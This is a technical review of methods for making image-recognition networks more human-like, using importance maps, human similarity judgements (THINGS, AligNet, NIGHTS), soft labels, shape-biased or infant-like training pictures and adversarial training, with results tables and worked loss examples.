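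Fel and colleagues report no experiment with random or mismatched maps, so general regularisation could account for some of the harmonizer's gains in accuracy. Linsley and colleagues' study gives stronger evidence for human maps, because boxes around the same regions did not help.

The benefit also depends on whether the training data contain a misleading clue that the maps can exclude. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts and pneumonia in X-rays. In one version of each task, the X-ray's source or angle of view was associated with the disease in 90% of training cases, and this relationship was reversed in the test. Masks marked the relevant part of the body.

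They compared Ross and colleagues' penalty with two others. GradMask takes the difference between the two class scores and penalises its gradient outside the mask. ActDiff gives the network a second copy of the picture with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises any difference between the network's features for the two copies. The table gives AUC.

| Training | Heart, misleading clue | Heart, no clue | Pneumonia, misleading clue | Pneumonia, no clue |
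|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Ross and colleagues' method, which had worked well on digits with grey squares, did not help on any of these tasks. On the misleading pneumonia pictures, ActDiff had a far higher AUC than the ordinary network, although its importance maps overlapped slightly less with the marked regions. When there was no misleading clue, ActDiff performed considerably worse than the ordinary network.

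One reason may be that a misleading clue can be spread across the whole image. If X-rays from one hospital are slightly brighter, for example, they are brighter inside the mask as well as outside it, so a network can rely on brightness even when its importance map covers exactly the right organ.

### Human-like maps without human-like vision

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a network's gradient map can change completely while its predictions stay the same. The softmax function depends only on differences between class scores, so adding the same function q(x) to every score has no effect on the probabilities:

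exp(S_k + q) / Σ_j exp(S_j + q) = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Adding the same function q to every class score S_k leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score from ∂S_k/∂x to ∂S_k/∂x + ∂q/∂x, and q can have any gradient. A network could therefore produce a map that highlights the cow's face while still recognising cows by the grass.

Any penalty that uses the gradient of a single class score has this loophole. Ross and colleagues' penalty avoids it by using log probabilities, which q does not change, and GradMask by using the difference between two scores. Harmonisation could have the loophole only if its gradient map is computed from the scores before softmax.

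The same problem affects probabilities, but less severely. Adding a ripple such as 0.001·sin(1000x) to an output changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. A gradient penalty can therefore change a network's gradient map a great deal while hardly changing its outputs.

More recent work on class activation maps also compares the classes. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) proposes three losses for tasks with two classes:

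- The difference between the two classes' maps has to match the human map.
- The map for the correct class has to match the human map, and the map for the wrong class has to match its inverse.
- The map for the correct class has to match the human map, and the map for the wrong class has to be the inverse of the network's own map for the correct class.

Adding the same values to both maps does not change the first loss. The other two losses discourage the fault in Rudin's husky example, where the maps for "husky" and "flute" looked essentially the same.

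The evidence is mixed on whether training with the harmonizer actually exploits such loopholes. The harmonised ViT became more like people in the timed animal test, which uses no gradient maps and which the loss does not reward. This suggests that training did change how the network uses pictures.

In *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to their paper, Fel, Felipe and colleagues also traced the ViT's attention through its layers. The correlation between these attention maps and human maps was 0.393 before harmonising and 0.38 after. Fel and colleagues infer that harmonising changes how the ViT combines information rather than where it attends. A ViT can therefore look much more human-like by one kind of map and no more so by another.

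Comparing a network's map with people's is more meaningful when the map is faithful, meaning that it shows the regions the network actually relies on. Ying and colleagues found that human-like maps went with more accurate answers only when the maps were also faithful.

Even a map that accurately shows which regions a network relies on can agree with people for an uninteresting reason. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of four captioning networks with the eye movements of 49 people, who either described a whole scene or said what a person in it was paying attention to. Networks with an LSTM, an older type of text generator, matched human gaze best. They reached 81–89% of the level of agreement between people, compared with 47–74% for networks with a transformer.

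But the LSTM networks spread their attention widely over each picture and changed it little between the two tasks. Their maps for the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people and 0.35 for the transformer networks. A broad map can score well by covering most of the places people look, even if it doesn't single out the places they look for a particular task.

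## Training networks on human judgements of similarity

Judgements of similarity describe how pictures relate to each other, for example that a fox is more like a cat than a starfish, whereas an importance map describes a single picture. Larger and more accurate networks do not reliably match these judgements better, so researchers have begun to train networks on the judgements themselves. This training can improve recognition from very few labelled examples, but it can also reduce accuracy considerably if nothing preserves what the network has already learned. The results also depend heavily on what kind of similarity people were asked to judge.

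### How a choice becomes a loss

Suppose a network describes each picture by two features, the first for an orange background and the second for being a mammal. The fox is (2, 1), the starfish (2, 0) and the cat (0, 1). The dot product can measure the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their values for each feature and adding the results. The softmax then turns the three pairs' similarities into probabilities. When a person picks the starfish as the odd one out, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the other pair, fox and cat. The last two columns show what happens if the first feature is halved and the second doubled.

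| Pair | Similarity | Probability | Similarity, adjusted | Probability, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and starfish | 4 | 0.936 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Fox and cat | 1 | 0.047 | 4 | 0.936 |
| Starfish and cat | 0 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.017 |

The original network picks the cat, and its loss is 3.07. The adjusted one picks the starfish, as people do, and its loss is 0.07. Training looks for adjustments that lower the average loss over many triplets:

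L_global = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(a, b)

where n is the number of triplets and a and b are the two pictures that the person left together.

This loss gives each pair of pictures the same similarity whatever the third picture is, so it cannot capture how context affects people's judgements. People may judge the similarity of the same two pictures differently depending on whether the third draws their attention to colour or to what the objects are for.

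### Why a naive fit loses detail

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used this loss to adjust already trained networks. They kept each network's weights fixed and learned a matrix W and a list of constants b that turn each picture's features x into new features Wx + b. In the example above, W multiplies the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 2.

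The human choices come from THINGS, whose triplets are drawn at random from 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object. A triplet might contain an aeroplane, an elephant and a football, but never two cats of different breeds, so the choices contain no information about how to tell breeds apart.

This causes a problem when the loss includes the usual penalty on large weights, λ‖W‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. Suppose the network has a third feature, ear shape, which distinguishes breeds of cat and is zero for all three pictures in the example. Changing its multiplier doesn't affect the loss for the triplet, but setting the multiplier to zero lowers the penalty, so training erases the feature.

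Muttenthaler and colleagues call the result the naive transform. Their alternative, the global transform, penalises the distance between W and a matrix that multiplies every feature by the same number:

λ‖W − mI‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves features unchanged, and m is the average of the entries on W's diagonal. With multipliers of 0.5 and 2 for the first two features, the penalties (before multiplying by λ) are:

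| Multiplier for ear shape | Naive penalty | Global penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 2.17 |
| 1.25 | 5.81 | 1.13 |

The naive penalty is lower when ear shape disappears, and the global penalty is lower when ear shape stays at the average strength of the other two.

The gLocal transform (for "global" and "local") adds a third term. For every ImageNet picture, it compares how similar the other pictures are before and after the transform, and penalises the differences. The full loss is

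L = (1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

where α sets the balance between agreeing with people and keeping each picture's neighbours in place. The best agreement on held-out human choices came at α = 0.1.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the damage by finding the nearest neighbour of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures in the features of a large CLIP network, before and after each transform. Only 12.2% of the pictures kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transform, compared with 73.7% after the global transform and 76.3% after gLocal. Most of the improvement over the naive transform therefore comes from the changed penalty.

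### What gLocal does for recognition

They then tested the transformed features on few-shot learning and anomaly detection. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier learns from a few labelled pictures per class, here five. In anomaly detection, the program has a set of normal pictures, such as pictures of cats, and has to flag test pictures that show anything else. It scores each test picture by its average distance from the five most similar normal ones. The table gives averages for the same CLIP network.

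| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Accuracy with five examples | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection (AUC) | 0.902 | 0.928 | 0.952 |

The naive transform and gLocal match human judgements equally well, but the naive transform lowers few-shot accuracy by 20 points while gLocal raises it by two. Greater human alignment can therefore come with a large loss or a small gain in accuracy, depending on how the transform treats the detail that the human choices do not cover. For every CLIP network, the simpler global transform scored within 0.6 points of gLocal on both tasks, so the extra local term made little difference.

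The gains were largest when the classes were broad and the test pictures showed different kinds of object from the training pictures. On a version of CIFAR-100 with such a shift, the anomaly detection score rose from 0.737 to 0.871. The effect was small with finer classes. Two CLIP networks trained on other data became slightly less accurate at naming textures and the 100 individual classes of CIFAR-100.

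Four networks trained only on ImageNet did not benefit in the same way. All four improved on the broadest few-shot task, ResNet-50 by almost 10 points, but accuracy fell in 18 of their 24 few-shot comparisons. VGG-16 dropped from 37.1% to 29.9% at recognising scenes. In the main anomaly tests, performance fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe this as no improvement, although performance fell on most tasks. They suggest that the transform can work only if the network's features already contain the concepts by which people organise objects. The transform is a matrix, which can strengthen, weaken and mix existing features but cannot add a missing one.

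They also checked whether any set of choices would have done as well as the human ones, which was the problem with the random importance maps that Shrestha and colleagues tested. They replaced each human choice with one of the two pictures the person had not picked, and fitted gLocal again. The CLIP networks then did much worse than with the real choices and slightly worse than with no transform, so the content of the human judgements matters.

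### AligNet: a teacher that imitates people

A matrix placed on top of a network can change only its final features. Retraining the whole network could do more, but 1,854 pictures are too few for that. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, November 2025) describes AligNet, a method that gets around this shortage. One network learns to imitate human choices and then judges millions of new triplets, and other networks learn from its answers.

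The imitating network, or teacher, is a large version of SigLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. The researchers fitted a matrix to its features using THINGS and the same penalty as the global transform. People disagree about many triplets, but each answer in THINGS records only one person's choice, so the researchers changed the target to estimates of how likely people are to choose each of the three pairs. The estimates came from VICE, a statistical model of all the answers.

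Suppose VICE estimates the probabilities as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a single recorded choice as the target, the loss for this triplet keeps falling as the network's probability for the chosen pair approaches 1. With VICE's estimates as the target, the loss is lowest when the network is exactly as unsure as people are. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p:

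KL = Σ p · ln(p/q)

It is zero when the two are the same. If the network's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.21.

The fitting raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The ceiling set by disagreement between people is 66.67%.

Next, the researchers ran the teacher on ImageNet's training pictures and sorted them into clusters by similarity, without using the class labels. To make a triplet, they drew two pictures from one cluster and a third from another. The teacher's probabilities for the three pairs served as soft labels. The main experiments used ten million triplets.

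Finally, they trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities:

L = average KL(teacher, student) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

Here θ are the student's weights and θ* are their values before this training. The second term pulls the weights back towards those values, which serves the same purpose as the penalty on W. A student's raw similarities can be very large, so the program divides them by 100 before applying the softmax. Otherwise, the softmax would give a near-certain answer for nearly every triplet.

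The students were seven vision transformers that had already learned from ImageNet labels, from captions, from matching pictures with text, or from pictures alone. Before AligNet, their accuracy on THINGS ranged from 34.8%, close to chance, to 51.2%. Afterwards, all seven scored between 59.4% and 62.5%.

### The Levels data

Random triplets mostly test broad distinctions, so the AligNet researchers collected a new set of human choices, called Levels, to test several levels of detail. They recruited 508 people online and kept the data of 473. They excluded people who got too many easy triplets wrong or failed to respond too often, and a few whose sessions were incomplete. Each person judged 330 triplets, and five people judged each triplet.

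Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from the same category, and boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. The researchers drew the pictures evenly from 717 groups of ImageNet classes so that the many dog breeds would not dominate. The table uses figures from the supplement to *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* to show how often four student models agreed with the majority of the five people, before and after AligNet.

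| Network | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36.1 → 67.7% | 46.0 → 60.0% | 88.7 → 94.0% |
| SigLIP (pictures and text) | 46.9 → 68.5% | 53.4 → 60.9% | 82.0 → 93.8% |
| DINOv1 (pictures alone) | 52.4 → 65.7% | 62.9 → 62.9% | 90.1 → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 (pictures alone) | 57.4 → 68.6% | 57.7 → 62.2% | 89.7 → 93.5% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

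The ordinary ViT-B could separate one category from another almost as reliably as people agree with each other, but its accuracy was close to chance on which categories belong together. One would expect this from its training, because the ImageNet loss only requires pictures of tabby cats to be separable from everything else, not nearer to other cats than to raccoons.

On coarse and boundary triplets, the students score above the agreement between people, but this does not mean that they predict human judgements better than people do. The researchers compare each network with the majority of five answers, and each person with the majority of the other four. Suppose three people choose the fox and two choose the cat. A network that chooses the fox matches the majority. Each person who chose the cat disagrees with the majority of the others, and each person who chose the fox faces a tie. A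 network that always gives the most popular answer will therefore score higher than a typical person on this measure.

The students' uncertainty also came to match people's more closely. People take longer over difficult choices, so the researchers compared people's response times with how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the three pairs. On coarse triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before AligNet and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. The loss never used response times, so this correlation is better evidence that the students resemble people generally than their accuracy on THINGS is.

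Language seems to supply some, but not all, of the same knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025 that handles both images and text, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of coarse triplets. That is more than any of the student models managed before AligNet training, but less than all of them managed afterwards.

### AligNet and accuracy

To test recognition, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its features. With one labelled picture per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases across ten image collections, including birds, flowers, textures and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose to 2.7 times its previous level.

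Accuracy also rose when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise dogs, for example, from some breeds and is tested on others. Every student improved on all four benchmarks. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks, unlike people, tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The average gains were smaller on noisy or blurred pictures (1.8 points) and on drawings and sculptures (1.4 points), and the SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both.

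These tests mostly use few labels or unusual pictures. The evidence is weaker for a classifier trained on all of ImageNet and tested on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The supplement gives a top-1 accuracy of 77.6% for ViT-B with AligNet and 75.7% for an ordinary ViT-B, but the second figure comes from another group's survey, and the two are probably not comparable. The same comparison shows a 38-point difference on noisy and blurred pictures (72.3% against 34.3%), whereas the researchers measured an average gain of 1.8 points in their own tests before and after AligNet. The best-matched evidence uses ImageNet pictures with corrected labels, on which the networks gained 1.5 points on average. AligNet probably does not reduce ordinary accuracy, and may raise it slightly.

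Networks that started out weaker generally gained more on BREEDS, and the newer SigLIP2 gained less than SigLIP. On the altered versions of ImageNet, AligNet made almost no difference to SigLIP2 or made it worse. The benefit may therefore shrink as the starting networks improve. Among networks trained on ImageNet labels, however, larger ones gained more. With ten examples per class, the smallest gained 2.4 points and the largest 8.3.

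The researchers also describe the new features as more interpretable, citing plots that reduce each picture's features to two numbers. After training with AligNet, animals and food form groups clearly separate from furniture, clothes and musical instruments. The plots show that the features are more orderly, but the researchers did not test whether people could understand or predict a network's decisions better.

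### How much of the gain comes from people?

AligNet's students could benefit both from having a larger network as teacher and from the human judgements they learn through it. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as teacher, without the matrix fitted to THINGS.

Most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy remained with an ordinary teacher, one not aligned to human judgements. The human data added a small but consistent gain across networks and collections. The 32 improvements out of 40 are therefore mainly evidence for learning from a good teacher, and only in small part for the human prior. The human data had a much larger effect on agreement with people. On THINGS, ViT-B's agreement rose from 34.9% to 47.5% with the ordinary teacher and to 60.5% with the human-aligned one. DINOv2's agreement fell slightly with the ordinary teacher,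 from 51.2% to 49.5%, but rose to 62.1% with the aligned one.

The human data may matter more on BREEDS. Even the teacher improved there when the researchers trained it on its own soft labels, and some students outperformed the teacher on one of the four benchmarks. The researchers see this as a sign that the human judgements contributed more than the teacher's other knowledge, but the clustering and the choice of triplets could also have helped.

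In a further experiment on what the human data changed, the researchers selected 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, for which the two versions of ViT-B gave the most different similarity scores. They asked 49 people to rate how alike the pictures were in content, ignoring style. These ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the version trained on human judgements and at −0.12 with those from the version trained without them. The latter often scored pictures as dissimilar when they differed only in style, such as a colour photograph and a black-and-white one of the same kind of object.

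The researchers also tried skipping the teacher and training the students directly on the 4.7 million choices in THINGS. The students' one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was nearly always lower than that of the original networks, which had not been trained on THINGS. They even agreed less with held-out human choices than students trained with AligNet did. They had evidently learned the peculiarities of the 1,854 pictures. When the researchers sampled AligNet's triplets at random, as in THINGS, the students were much less accurate than when the triplets were made from clusters. Triplets made from the ImageNet labels worked as well as those made from clusters.

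### Judgements of appearance: the NIGHTS data

For THINGS, people compared different kinds of object. For NIGHTS, they chose which of two computer-generated pictures was more like a reference picture, when all three showed roughly the same thing. The pictures differ in pose, layout, colour, shape or the number of objects. NIGHTS includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed, about 20,000 in total.

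In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained several networks on NIGHTS with a different loss:

L = max(0, 0.05 − y · (d₀ − d₁))

Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the reference to the first and second of the other two pictures, each equal to one minus the cosine similarity. The number y is 1 if people chose the second picture and −1 if they chose the first. Suppose d₀ is 0.30, d₁ is 0.28 and people chose the second picture. The network also places that picture closer to the reference, but only by 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. If d₁ falls to 0.25 or less while d₀ stays the same, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training. If people had chosen the first picture, the loss at the original distances would be 0.07.

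The researchers trained a small set of added weights and kept the original weights fixed. They compared six networks, one of which combined three others, before and after this training.

Counting improved most consistently. The program estimates the number of objects in a picture from the most similar pictures whose counts are already known. The error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons, and for DINOv2 it fell from 1.18 objects to 0.84 on one collection of artificial scenes. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that people considered the number of objects when they judged similarity, so the networks learned to do the same.

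All six networks also became better at finding a shop's photograph of a garment from a customer's snapshot. The combined network ranked the right garment first 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. Results improved in 16 of 20 comparisons for marking which object each pixel belongs to, and in 27 of 36 for estimating distance from the camera. DINO improved more consistently than DINOv2 on both of these tasks.

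Accuracy on ordinary classification fell in 35 of 42 comparisons across seven datasets of natural images. The table shows four of these datasets.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Cats and dogs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 88.9 → 87.7% | 99.7 → 97.9% | 95.9 → 89.7% | 81.9 → 77.0% |
| CLIP | 76.5 → 76.4% | 95.5 → 93.4% | 87.6 → 85.5% | 80.6 → 78.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 82.4 → 75.8% | 97.0 → 93.5% | 90.4 → 83.7% | 82.3 → 76.6% |

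Five of the seven gains were on one collection of house-number photographs. Results on satellite and medical images were mixed, and most of the changes there were small.

A likely reason for the losses is that two pictures can look alike and still belong to different classes. Two breeds of dog in the same pose on the same lawn are very similar by the standards of NIGHTS, and placing them close together makes the breeds harder for a network to separate. Sundaram and colleagues give this explanation for the losses on fine distinctions. It applies less well to scenes, where accuracy also fell.

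The drop cannot simply come from training on artificial images, because one of the networks, SynCLR, had already learned from artificial images and its accuracy still fell on six of the seven natural datasets.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained networks on the same number of triplets from other sources. Training on BAPPS, in which people compare distorted copies of small image patches, or on triplets made from ImageNet labels had little effect on counting or on finding garments. Training on THINGS made both worse. NIGHTS helped most, but its benefit for finding garments shrank with longer training. Performance rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the original network's.

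### When the prior raises or lowers accuracy

The amount of labelled data explains part of the pattern. A linear classifier gives each class a weighted sum of the features. Applied to gLocal's features, with weights v and a constant c, the score is

v · (Wx + b) + c = (Wᵀv) · x + (v · b + c)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The right-hand side is just another weighted sum of the original features x. As long as W can be reversed, every linear classifier on the new features has an exact equivalent on the old ones. gLocal therefore cannot raise the best accuracy that a linear classifier could reach with unlimited labels.

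The transform W can change which classifier training finds from a few examples. The usual penalty on large weights favours the features that W has enlarged, which are the ones people use to group objects. This agrees with the theory that a prior helps most when labelled pictures are scarce, and Muttenthaler and colleagues did find the largest benefits with small training sets. The naive transform does so much damage because it shrinks some features almost to nothing, and a classifier would need enormous weights to recover them.

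AligNet and the training on NIGHTS change the network itself, so they can add or destroy information. But the distinction between having information and giving it weight is still useful. On the artificial scenes, all six networks in the NIGHTS experiments became better at counting by looking up similar pictures. When Sundaram and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier to name the exact number of objects, accuracy fell for five of the six, including SynCLR, which dropped from 90.9% to 81.7%. After the training on NIGHTS, the number of objects had more influence on which pictures were similar, but a classifier with enough labels could extract it more precisely from the original features. Scoring may account for some of the contrast, because answering six instead of five is a small error in the first test but counts as wrong in the second.

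The type of judgement also matters. Choices between different kinds of object helped networks to recognise broad categories, including members they had not seen. Judgements of pose, layout and number helped with tasks that depend on those properties but reduced accuracy at naming species and breeds. The type of judgement may not explain all of this difference, because the successful uses of THINGS all included a term that preserved the original network's structure. Training on THINGS without such a term reduced accuracy in both studies that tried it. Training on NIGHTS with a term that keeps each picture's neighbours in place would show how much of the lost classification accuracy comes from the judgements and how much from failing to preserve what the network had already learned.

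## Changing the labels and images so that they carry human biases

Researchers usually add importance maps and similarity judgements to training through an extra term in the loss, but they can also put human biases into the labels or images and leave the rest of training mostly unchanged. Most methods of this kind change accuracy on ordinary images by only a few points in either direction, and several help with distorted or unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore changes too small for people to notice, usually reduces accuracy more, and researchers disagree about whether this drop is avoidable.

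### Training on the spread of human answers

An ordinary label names a single class even if people disagree about the picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, kept the disagreement. They asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck, and collected about 51 answers per picture. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to identify. The loss compares the network's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each class:

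L = −Σ h_k · ln p_k

where h_k is the share of people who chose class k and p_k is the network's probability for it. Suppose 70% of people call a picture a cat, 25% a dog and 5% a deer.

| Network's probabilities (cat, dog, deer) | Loss with "cat" as the only label | Loss with human answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

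As in AligNet, the loss computed against human answers is lowest for the network that is exactly as unsure as people. Unlike the loss with a single label, it also distinguishes between the last two networks.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of convolutional network on 9,000 of these pictures at a time. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that researchers normally use for training, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a set of less typical examples, such as gazelles that count as deer, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The gains are small, but every network improved on every test set. The gains may depend on the small number of training pictures. With the same number of answers, the researchers could have labelled half a million pictures once each.

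Part of the benefit may come from using less certain labels of any kind. Mixup, which blends pictures and their labels, also makes labels less certain, but without using human judgements of uncertainty. DenseNet matched held-out human answers better when trained on human labels than with mixup (a cross-entropy of 0.32 against 0.36), but matched the ordinary labels less well (0.17 against 0.13).

### Broad categories before narrow ones

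People usually identify an animal as a dog faster than as a chihuahua, and children learn the word "dog" earlier. In *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, Wang and Cottrell (2015) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, in the same order, first on 308 everyday categories chosen with the help of online workers and then on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They started every breed of dog with the output weights for "dog". The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct class is among the network's first five choices.

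| Training before the final 1,000-class stage | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 other categories, chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 everyday categories, output weights discarded | 81.48% |
| 308 everyday categories, output weights kept | 82.14% |

About half of the two-point gain came from longer training. The everyday categories added roughly one more point, mostly through the output weights.

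In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) started with even broader groups. They trained a small network on ten groups, such as mammals and fruit, and then on 30 categories within them, such as dogs and bananas. It was 88% accurate on the 30 categories, compared with 90% for a network trained only on those. The difference is about nine of the 467 test pictures and could be due to chance. The network trained first on broad groups was more robust to noise and blur, and its features best predicted human similarity judgements. These results suggest that a network trained on broad categories, like Mehta's, can learn narrower classes afterwards and still agree well with people.

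### Removing texture from the training pictures

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) measured a shape bias of 96% for people and 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on pictures with conflicting shape and texture. To raise the network's shape bias, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps most of the object's overall shape but replaces its texture, so texture no longer helps to identify the class.

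Repainting the pictures makes the task much harder for a network that can use only small patches. A BagNet limited to patches nine pixels wide had a top-5 accuracy of 70% when trained and tested on ordinary pictures, but 10% when trained and tested on repainted ones. The accuracy of ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of a picture, fell only from 93% to 79%.

Training ResNet-50 on repainted pictures raised its shape bias to 81%. The table shows how this training affected performance on ordinary pictures. The detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds and names objects in a separate set of photographs.

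| Training pictures | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The network with a shape bias of 81% lost 16 points of accuracy, so the table does not show that a network can rely on shape as much as people do without losing accuracy. The half-point gain came from a different network, and it is weak evidence given the errors in ImageNet's labels and the extra training. The improvement in object detection is larger and more convincing. The network trained only on repainted pictures also did better than the ordinary one on almost every kind of distorted picture, but not on blurred ones.

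Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the diagnosis of texture bias in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Pictures with conflicting clues show which clue a network favours, but not how much it relies on each. The team suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and measured the effect on recognition. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance. If so, repainted pictures help partly because they force a network to combine local shapes into a whole.

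### An infant's view of the training pictures

Infants see blurred, faintly coloured and low-contrast scenes, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, altered training pictures to follow this development from birth to age 25. For colour, they blend a grey version of each picture with the original:

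picture at age t = (1 − S_t) · grey + S_t · colour

where S_t rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. For sharpness, they blur the picture by an amount that falls with age. Eyesight of 20/600, with which a person sees at 20 feet what normal sight makes out at 600, corresponds to a blur of about four pixels in a picture 100 pixels wide. For contrast, they split the picture into wave patterns from coarse to fine and delete those weaker than a threshold, which also falls with age. The strong patterns that remain mostly carry the object's overall structure.

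The researchers trained three versions of ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. Each pass through the pictures simulated four months of development in the version chosen for accuracy, two months in a balanced version, and one month in the version chosen for shape. Slower development means the network trains longer on poor pictures. An ordinary network was 63.0% accurate, with a shape bias of 34%. The version chosen for accuracy was 65.0% accurate, with a shape bias of 70%. The balanced version had a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version chosen for shape had a shape bias of 90%, about the level of a four-year-old.

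A large increase in shape bias therefore came with a small gain in accuracy, but increasing it further lowered accuracy. Most of these figures come from a single training run per version, and Lu and colleagues chose their settings partly by the shape bias they produced. A separate test makes the result more credible. It used pictures where the parts of a scene together form a hidden shape. The version chosen for shape, trained on ImageNet, named the shape 36% of the time, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on repainted pictures. A network can evidently score well on pictures with conflicting clues and still fail to recognize a large shape.

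Most earlier work of this kind used only blur. Here, blur alone raised shape bias from 34% to just 41%, while contrast changes alone raised it to 73%. The network also relied more on shape when it trained on the simulated ages in sequence than when the researchers shuffled them. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) extends the idea to videos, adding smooth change over time to the gradual improvement in colour and sharpness. Its networks learned without labels and became more robust to distorted pictures.

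### Templates from imagined objects

An early experiment tried to extract human biases without using any pictures of the objects concerned. In 2015 Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, generated 150,000 random lists of features and used a program to turn each list into a picture. The results looked like noise, but online workers sometimes thought they saw a car or a person in them. The template for "car" is

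c = μ_car − μ_noise

where μ_car is the average of the feature lists in which workers saw a car, and μ_noise is the average of the rest. A photograph's score is the dot product of its features and the template.

The researchers also constrained the weights of an ordinary classifier to point within about 30 degrees of the template. The table gives average precision, which is 100 when every photograph of the object ranks above every photograph without it.

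| Object | Chance | Template alone | One example | One example and template | Five examples | Five examples and template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 32.3 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Television | 2.6 | 23.8 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| Fire hydrant | 0.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

The template helped most with a single example and less with five, as the theory of scarce data predicts. The features came from a network trained on ImageNet, so the method still depended on labelled photographs. The template also depends on who imagined it. When workers looked for a sports ball, the template from workers in India was red, like a cricket ball, and the one from American workers was brown or orange, like an American football or a basketball.

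### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. To a person it looks the same as before. Adversarial training uses this fact about people as a prior: a change that people cannot see should not change the answer. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the objective as

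min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

where x is the picture, y its label, θ the network's weights and δ the change to the picture. If ε is 4/255, no colour value can change by more than 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. For each batch, the training program first looks for the most damaging change. It moves the pixels several times in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change larger than ε. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

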